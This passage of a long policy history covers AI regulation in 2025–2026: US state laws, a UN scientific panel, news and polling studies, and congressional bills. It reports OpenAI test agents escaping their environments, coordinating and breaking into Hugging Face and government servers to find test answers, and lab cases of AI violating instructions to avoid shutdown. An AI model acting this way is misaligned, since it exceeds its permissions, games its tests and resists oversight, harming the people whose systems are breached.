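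In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states with AI laws would risk losing federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote against the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

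Expert warnings about catastrophe played little visible part in that vote. Senators talked about children, musicians and the right of states to govern themselves, and the vote protected state laws on deepfakes as well as any future ones on frontier AI. It was still the most useful vote of the year in Congress for people worried about extinction, because state legislatures, the only ones ready to act on their concern, remained free to do so.

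Supporters of the ban tried again. In September, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, as Common Dreams reported. Republican leaders looked for a way to add a similar clause to the annual defence bill but gave up in December. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order could discourage state legislators but could not repeal existing state laws.

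The AI industry also prepared for the elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules. Meta set up its own committees. In November Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

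This spending is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but its effect on legislators is harder to establish, because a politician who drops a bill to avoid a hostile advertising campaign has no reason to say so. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so the industry was spending to keep existing policy in place, which the study of 98 lobbying issues found to be easier than changing it. In New York and California, by contrast, bills were already advancing.

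### California and New York

The academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 recommended in a June 2025 report that developers disclose more about their safety practices. Scott Wiener rewrote his proposal to follow their advice, and Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who raise the alarm. Fines can reach $1 million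 per violation. The law omits SB 1047's special liability for disasters.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, in June 2025. The original text would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only once legislators had agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed version dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee the companies. The act takes effect in January 2027.

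| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published or written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

These are the first American statutes written mainly for the dangers that Hinton and Bengio had described, and in California the warning became a binding rule. SB 53 succeeded because it required less than SB 1047. Companies that had fought the earlier bill could accept a duty to publish plans that most of them had already promised at Seoul to write, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The politics were also unusually favourable, since Democrats controlled both state governments and Congress had not legislated on the subject. Most other states had no such law.

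Compliance is harder to judge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own plan called for. OpenAI denied it. A year earlier, before SB 53 was in force, a company that departed from its safety plan would have broken only a voluntary commitment.

### Safety as a security question

The US government did take one step towards overseeing frontier models, prompted by fear of cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which officials identify the most capable models through a classified process, and developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out any licence or mandatory approval.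 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies.

The order suggests that warnings had more effect when they described a danger that existing agencies could handle, as in the federal documents of 2016 to 2020. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect on schedule in August 2026.

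### How the news ranks the risks

Two studies published in 2025 measured which AI dangers the press stresses. Both collected English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024, so they describe coverage from before the turn towards growth. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 articles from 115 outlets in six countries. GPT-4o, a language model, picked out articles that mentioned effects of AI, summarised the harmful effects, and sorted them into seven risk categories. At each of the two sorting steps, the researchers checked the model against 300 examples they had labelled themselves. It scored 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some harm was reported in 12,385 articles. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each category, and an article could count towards several.

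| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Misuse came first in four of the six countries, and social and economic harm in the other two. The category that includes loss of control, dangerous abilities and ordinary failures was not among the leading categories in any country. Its share was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%).

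The larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used the same method on 42,853 articles from 27 countries, with categories drawn from the articles. Harm to society came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risk came fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risk. Talk of extinction had not pushed out coverage of other risks, which agrees with what Bruinsma and colleagues found in Swedish opinion pages.

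In the United States, the ranking varied with politics. The six-country study divided 7,893 American articles by the leaning of the outlet. Right-wing outlets mentioned misuse more often than left-wing ones (in 43.1% of articles against 36.2%) and discrimination more often (36.1% against 24.9%), but social and economic harm less often (25.7% against 36.7%). The same label could cover opposite complaints. Misuse included the government making AI "woke" in right-wing outlets and spreading far-right propaganda in left-wing ones. Discrimination included bias against conservatives in right-wing outlets and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant black woman after a facial recognition error in left-wing ones. When they wrote about failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets focused on weak safeguards and right-wing outlets on extinction and loss of control.

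Policy under Trump seems to have followed the right-wing list. Common Dreams judged his July 2025 order against "woke" AI in the federal government to be his most notable AI regulation as of February 2026. This does not show that the coverage caused the order, because Republican politicians supplied much of what right-wing outlets printed.

Both studies left out news in other languages and most paywalled articles, and they counted a passing mention the same as a front-page investigation. They also used the same database and software, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

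### Worried about AI, voting on something else

Polls from this period show a gap between public concern about AI and the priority people gave it, which was still there at the 2026 election. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried, although they read about different dangers. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited.

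Most Americans also sided with the warners when polls asked them to choose between AI policies. In the spring of 2025, 80% told Gallup that the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its superintelligence statement, 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe, or never built. But when Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, around 1% or less named technology of any kind. A senator could conclude from these polls that supporting AI rules carried little political risk, and ignoring them only slightly more.

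### A scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

In September 2024 a UN advisory group recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to the one on climate change, and a regular meeting of governments to discuss its findings. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, after months of negotiation led by Spain and Costa Rica. The resolution limited both to non-military uses of AI.

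The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 panel members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's competence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert.

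The panel, which Bengio and Ressa chair, released its first report at the start of July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between rapidly improving abilities and weak methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel could not say how far AI raises the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether the more than 40 kinds of AI governance now in use have any real effect.

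Policymakers face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. The panel cannot tell them which to choose, because its mandate requires its work to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also led, makes no specific recommendations either, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

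Forty experts from every region, including China, Russia and the United States, had broadly agreed that the fears the White House set aside in 2016 deserve attention, though none of them had to endorse every point.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common ways to test systems and assign responsibility, and proposed a pledge under which companies would prove an AI product safe before children could use it (summarised in Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). The meeting produced a summary of the discussion but no binding commitments.

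### Does a panel raise the priority or replace it?

Governments can show concern by creating an expert panel without giving anything up, so it is reasonable to suspect that the UN's AI panel is a substitute for action. Scientific assessments led to more action on ozone than on climate, partly because the Montreal Protocol set limits that governments could tighten as the evidence came in. The AI panel reports to a Dialogue that has no such limits.

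Most countries, though, have no frontier developers to regulate and few people able to examine the models they use. The panel gives them an independent account of the risks, which they lacked before. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July, some participants said the report had widened the UN's attention beyond helping poorer countries build AI to include safety and security.

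The consultations before Geneva are the best measure of priority, and they are less encouraging. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put building their own AI capacity first. The panel's report came later and may yet change that ranking. The substitution charge is stronger against the governments that could act. The United States, where the developers are based, opposed even a UN study of the problem. China supported the study, but that same summer it promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which 29 countries signed up to found.

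The panel's members serve until February 2029. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has given it no mandate to meet after that.

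## August to December 2026: a resignation, an election and no federal law

The UN panel's July report took its examples of disobedient AI from laboratory tests. Two weeks later, on 16 July 2026, the public learned of a case outside the laboratory when Hugging Face, whose website developers use to store and share models and code, disclosed that an AI agent acting on its own had broken into part of the company's systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had done it. Within two months the possible loss of human control over AI was leading the American evening news, and members of Congress from both parties were demanding a law, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

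### Agents outside their test environments

Babel's *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how OpenAI tested new models in closed environments between May and July, with some safeguards loosened to see what the models could do. At one point the agents were told to find a file that did not exist. They looked for weaknesses in the software around them, got onto the internet, contacted one another and pooled their best ideas. They then attacked servers at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to their tests. They got into several of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, and OpenAI took almost a week to trace them and switch them off.

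More cases came out in the following weeks. In May and June OpenAI's agents had also targeted a university library in New Mexico, a site called Data USA that publishes US employment and education figures, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They got into a government portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google and Meta reported that their own models had escaped control during tests, and Anthropic reported a similar scare.

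Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that a disaster leads to new policy when its cause and harm are clear and organised groups have a proposal ready. The cause was unusually clear here, because OpenAI, the company responsible, admitted it. The harm was small compared with that of an oil spill. Proposals came quickly. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Also in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to join an international effort to limit the autonomous development of AI.

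In August, Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that no federal AI framework had yet left committee in either chamber, although the White House had published a blueprint in March. Leaders of both parties had responded coolly to a bipartisan proposal. The administration introduced a security review for advanced models in early August, but it was voluntary and its terms were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

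### Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, posted his resignation on X at 8:04 p.m. Washington time on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, images and code. He had spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic only that summer. By one count, the thread got more than 123 million views in 24 hours. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several, so the thread reached fewer people than that. The figure was still extraordinary for an account with almost no earlier posts.

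Coxon revealed no secrets. When *Wired* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He rejects the word "whistleblower", and in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* he explained that he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after the thread appeared. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stressed that today's models pose a fairly low risk and that he was worried about later systems able to improve themselves. Most of the headlines left out this qualification. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that in his experience more senior people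 at AI companies tend to worry more.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Two days later President Trump called the danger a hoax, and that evening AI was the top story on ABC, NBC and CBS. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla 2026), published by a conservative group that monitors the press, accused ABC and NBC of spreading hysteria. The newscasts came six days after the resignation, when the story had become a quarrel between the industry's leaders and the president. Each side's reply gave editors something new to report, whereas an ongoing danger alone does not.

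### Washington replies

The next morning, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in support of a bill he and Representative Greg Casar had announced five days before the resignation. Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for his own bill, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special House session. On 9 September, OpenAI urged congressional offices to act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

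Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee with the most power over AI legislation, found the thread "highly concerning". He also recalled that Musk had told him on his podcast a year earlier that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity. That estimate was at least as high as Hubinger's and came from one of the most famous men in the world. The senators learned little in September that they could not have known before, but now their voters were hearing it at the same time, eight weeks before an election.

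Trump dismissed the concern within two days. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that on 10 September he said he was not worried about AI leading to human extinction. By 14 September he was writing of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and claiming that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Du Pont backed limits on CFCs in 1986, but it expected to sell the replacement. Amodei and Altman have no obvious substitute to sell, so his question was reasonable, and one possible answer is that they were sincerely afraid.

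House Speaker Mike Johnson took a softer line, saying that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quoted a post in which David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Neither man addressed the reason the companies gave for wanting help. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, and competitors who agree on a common pace may break antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for an antitrust waiver to allow such an agreement, and a waiver was among the proposals in Congress.

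The disagreement only partly followed party lines. The retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis objected to the word "hoax", and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke in favour of restricting AI at the same Washington event as Sanders. According to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", but Democrats seemed ready to wait for the majority they expected to win.

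### Six bills and one objection

Congress had many AI proposals to consider when it returned on 14 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several of the bills in the table.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Audits of large developers, and power for the commerce secretary to suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
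| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the government may order them to |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | A kill switch under the company's control |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
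| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass his AI "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, the Senate's fastest route. A bill can pass this way without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy rejected that as another delay (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul's question was a fair one about a broadly worded bill, and a committee hearing would have been the usual place to settle it.

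The Frontier Act had the widest support, but it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. This made it unpopular with some Democrats and some of the safety groups that most wanted a federal law, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz was working on a different bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who doubted that it would get any traction. Several Republican senators said they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, the day after AI led all three newscasts.

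In a letter pressing for a vote on their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks. Solender (2026), who reports the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that the parties in Congress often cooperate only after a crisis. Kennedy told reporters that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the House's six-week recess until it had passed safeguards, but he had already ruled out emergency action.

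Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had acted quickly in the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. People were already losing their savings or their lives in those crises, whereas in September 2026 the case for acting rested on a forecast and a series of break-ins carried out by software.

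### The accord

On 29 September Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day he hosted the heads of the leading technology companies for lunch at the White House, then announced that the companies had signed an agreement.

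The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* is one page long. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They promised four measures: controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of independent board members to see that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

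The audit and the board committee are new compared with the promises companies made in 2023, and a board that has received a bad report in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But none of the four measures obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model, which several of the same companies had promised to do at Seoul in 2024. The day before the lunch, OpenAI postponed its Astra 6.1 model because it failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). So a company can hold back a model voluntarily, but if OpenAI had released this one anyway, nobody outside the company would have known about the failed tests.

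The accord also states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, a line that supporters of regulation can quote to the White House. Johnson himself called the accord a statement of principles, conceding how little it requires now. The same day, Trump signed an executive order that did have immediate force, directing federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows.

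### The election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November by much larger margins than forecasters had expected. Lau and colleagues put the new House at no fewer than 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans and the new Senate at 56 to 44. Several candidates who had campaigned partly on AI won seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed safety bill and its successor, will enter the House. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. William Lawrence won a Michigan House seat after campaigning against a local data centre, and he also wants to pause AI development.

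One exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A town that votes against a data centre can often keep it out, because the building needs local land, water and permits. In 1982, campaigners for a nuclear freeze won nearly all their referendums but got no treaty, because voters in Vermont could only ask Washington and Moscow to freeze their arsenals.

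Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need Republican votes to pass a law that Trump opposes. If every Democrat votes in favour, a bill needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Democrats have not agreed on what to pass. Lori Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. That would please safety groups but might lose her Republican votes. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has chairs from both parties and plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

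80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and regards AI as one of the world's most serious problems, proposed working around the veto after the election. Congress could attach AI provisions to bills that keep the government running, hold up nominees, and question company staff under oath. The group still thought a law strong enough to slow the industry would need another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. This doubt is more credible coming from advocates of a law, who have reason to be optimistic about its chances.

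### What has force, and whom it binds

Research on politics and the press found that coverage influences speeches more easily than laws. The speed of the first replies to Coxon and the form of the accord fit that finding well. It is more useful to ask what enforceable action the federal government, the states or other governments took after 8 September.

The clearest federal example was an interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted American chips in data centres abroad. It followed reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for Beijing. Johnson and Jeffries both want the annual defence bill to include more limits on chip sales. As in October 2022, when Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips, the two parties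 found it easier to regulate what goes to China than what American companies build.

The Senate also took up electricity costs. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on consumers' power costs as the only AI-related action Congress could plausibly take before the election. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would direct energy regulators to protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power. Neither chamber had by then voted on a bill about the danger Coxon had described.

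The laws that require frontier developers to deal with catastrophic risk (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act) all predate the warning. The states could add to them before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that the growing number of state laws was raising pressure on Congress. Companies that face different rules in many states have a reason to want a single federal law.

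### Why this warning spread

Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies had all warned of extinction in 2023, but their warnings did not have as sudden an effect as Coxon's. Commentators offered four explanations for the difference, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Serving colleagues publicly confirmed Coxon's claim within hours, and his chief executive largely agreed within days. Earlier insiders mostly lacked such support, and an employer would usually contradict a departing employee who accused it of gambling with people's lives. Coxon also gave up money to speak, and people tend to trust a warning from someone who loses by giving it, but other insiders had done the same. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists several, among them Hinton and two former leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Jan Leike and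 Ilya Sutskever, all three far better known than Coxon. The July statement by 1,386 employees is stronger evidence that a warning from insiders does not always draw wide attention, because it came from people inside the companies, after the Hugging Face attack, and asked for government action. By Hindustan Times' account, none of the developments before September caught the world's attention by itself.

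The incidents seem to be the best explanation for why legislators took the warning seriously. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill because of them, before anyone had heard of Coxon. Hawley and Blumenthal cited them in their letter, and Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack. Since 2014 sceptics had been able to answer that machines escaping human control belonged in films, but after July they had to argue about how serious the escapes were. Yet the incidents alone were not enough to make Congress act quickly, as the delay in August showed, though the summer recess may explain part of that delay.

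Sacks attributed the reaction to an organised network. The newsletter Amuse on X, which shares his politics, set out the case. *The Wall Street Journal* published its story on the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so someone had briefed the paper. The first three people to share the thread with comments all worked for groups that want AI regulation. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had recommended large grants to Kokotajlo's group and to one of the others. Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave.

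Coxon denied it. He told the Fox News presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one, and told Hindustan Times that he decided alone to leave the industry and afterwards asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The two answers are compatible if he meant that nobody prompted him to act, though the first omits the advice. The newsletter concedes that no document shows anyone directing a post and that the known facts fit either account. Most people with something to announce would give a newspaper an advance interview.

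A network probably helped the thread in its first hour. But the same groups had used the same skills to promote the Red Lines call and the statement on superintelligence in 2025, and neither came near 123 million views. Organisation is also not evidence of bad faith. The campaign against landmines was better organised and better connected than anything behind Coxon. Sacks's larger claim, that leading companies want rules to shut out smaller rivals, is hard to reconcile with the claim by Trump, who also opposed regulation, that the same rules would bankrupt those companies.

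Hindustan Times found a connection that goes back further than Sacks's timeline. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a schoolboy, and the book shaped how he saw the danger. The White House set Bostrom's argument aside in 2016, but ten years later it came back to Washington through Coxon, who had gone to work in the industry. Studies of weekly news coverage can't detect effects that take this long.

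Grievances over jobs and data centres had made AI unpopular before September, which may have made the public more receptive to warnings about it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found 48% of adults very concerned about people being unable to find work, up from 29% in October 2022. These grievances explain the ballot measures much better than the thread does. Coxon did not mention electricity bills, and the legislators who answered him mostly talked about hacking and loss of control.

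Researchers could separate the four explanations with evidence that nobody has yet published.

- Polls that asked the same question about loss of control every few weeks from June to October would show whether concern jumped after 21 July or after 8 September.
- X's records of how the thread travelled could show whether it depended on the advocacy groups' followers or took off elsewhere, and Coxon's messages with the *Journal* would settle what he arranged.
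- Comparing places with and without data-centre disputes would test the role of local anger.
- An experiment could show people the same warning and attribute it at random to a resigning employee, a professor or a chief executive. Mitts and Raviv had already varied the source of messages about other AI harms in this way.

Until such work exists, the most plausible account is that the incidents made the warning believable and the resignation gave the press a person and a date to report.

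### Concern, priority and the news in autumn

Polls before the election found that many people were worried about AI, but more were worried about the cost of living. In Pew's survey of 5,062 adults, taken between 28 September and 4 October after three weeks of alarming news about AI, 50% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Slightly fewer were very concerned about jobs, and only 21% about the stock market. But 74% were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, 73% about food and consumer goods, 69% about healthcare and 66% about housing. Concern about petrol and energy had risen 14 points since July because of the war with Iran.

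Pew asked about AI's role in the economy, so its figure is weak evidence about fear of extinction. The exit poll's 56% also covered data centres, and only about a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll had called AI crucial. 80,000 Hours, which wanted to rank AI higher, called it "maybe the fourth or fifth" most important driver of the vote. That is still a remarkable rise for a subject that almost no one named as the country's main problem in 2025.

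CARMA, a media analysis company, examined 3,481 articles from 500 leading outlets in 44 countries and territories between July and September. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) summarises the results for a public relations site.

| Measure | Before | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive articles | 47% (first half of 2026) | 32% |
| Balanced articles | 12% (first half of 2026) | 32% |
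| Articles that framed AI as a risk or harm | 28% (2025) | 41% |

In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals that CARMA identified and excitement 32%, the first time fear had come out ahead. But the share of articles that were neither positive nor balanced, and so presumably negative or neutral, fell from 41% to 36%. The change came more from reporters adding the dangers to stories that used to cover only the promise than from reporters turning hostile.

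CARMA gives shares rather than monthly totals, and with about seven articles per outlet for the quarter, its figures are clearly based on a sample. They can show a change of tone but not how much coverage AI received, which we would need to know for a comparison with Anthony Downs's cycle of public attention. September looks like his stage of alarmed discovery, and the later arguments about losing to China and stifling growth look like the stage at which people start to consider the cost of acting. By November there was a newer story. After an introduction on the election results, Lau and colleagues' review of that month turns first to the Huang affair and the sale of chips to China. The technology executive senators questioned in public on 3 December was Huang, and they asked mainly about that subject.

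This does not establish that attention to loss of control has faded, and new incidents can restart the cycle. Supporters of the nuclear freeze could point to Hiroshima and decades of tests, but no new nuclear attack revived attention after coverage faded. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, modeled on the freeze and costing over a million dollars, to halt frontier AI development. Climate change, which has had a scientific panel and a treaty for more than three decades, may be the more instructive precedent. In a Gallup survey of voters in October 2026, reported in UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 29% called it extremely important to their vote, the lowest share among 11 issues.

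### Support abroad

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It asks companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

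AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into Medicare data.

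Two thirds of the speakers mentioned AI, but far fewer governments put their names to a particular expectation. The two-thirds share is similar to the share of states that signed the landmine treaty in December 1997, but a mention in a speech is far weaker than a signature, and some of the speakers wanted more access to AI rather than limits on it.

| Text | Governments | Share of UN members | United States and China |
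|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 15% | Both signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | At most 21 | 11% | Neither signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 | 3% | Neither signed |

(The European Union signed at Bletchley and the president of the European Commission endorsed the Call for Control, so the table leaves one signatory out of each.)

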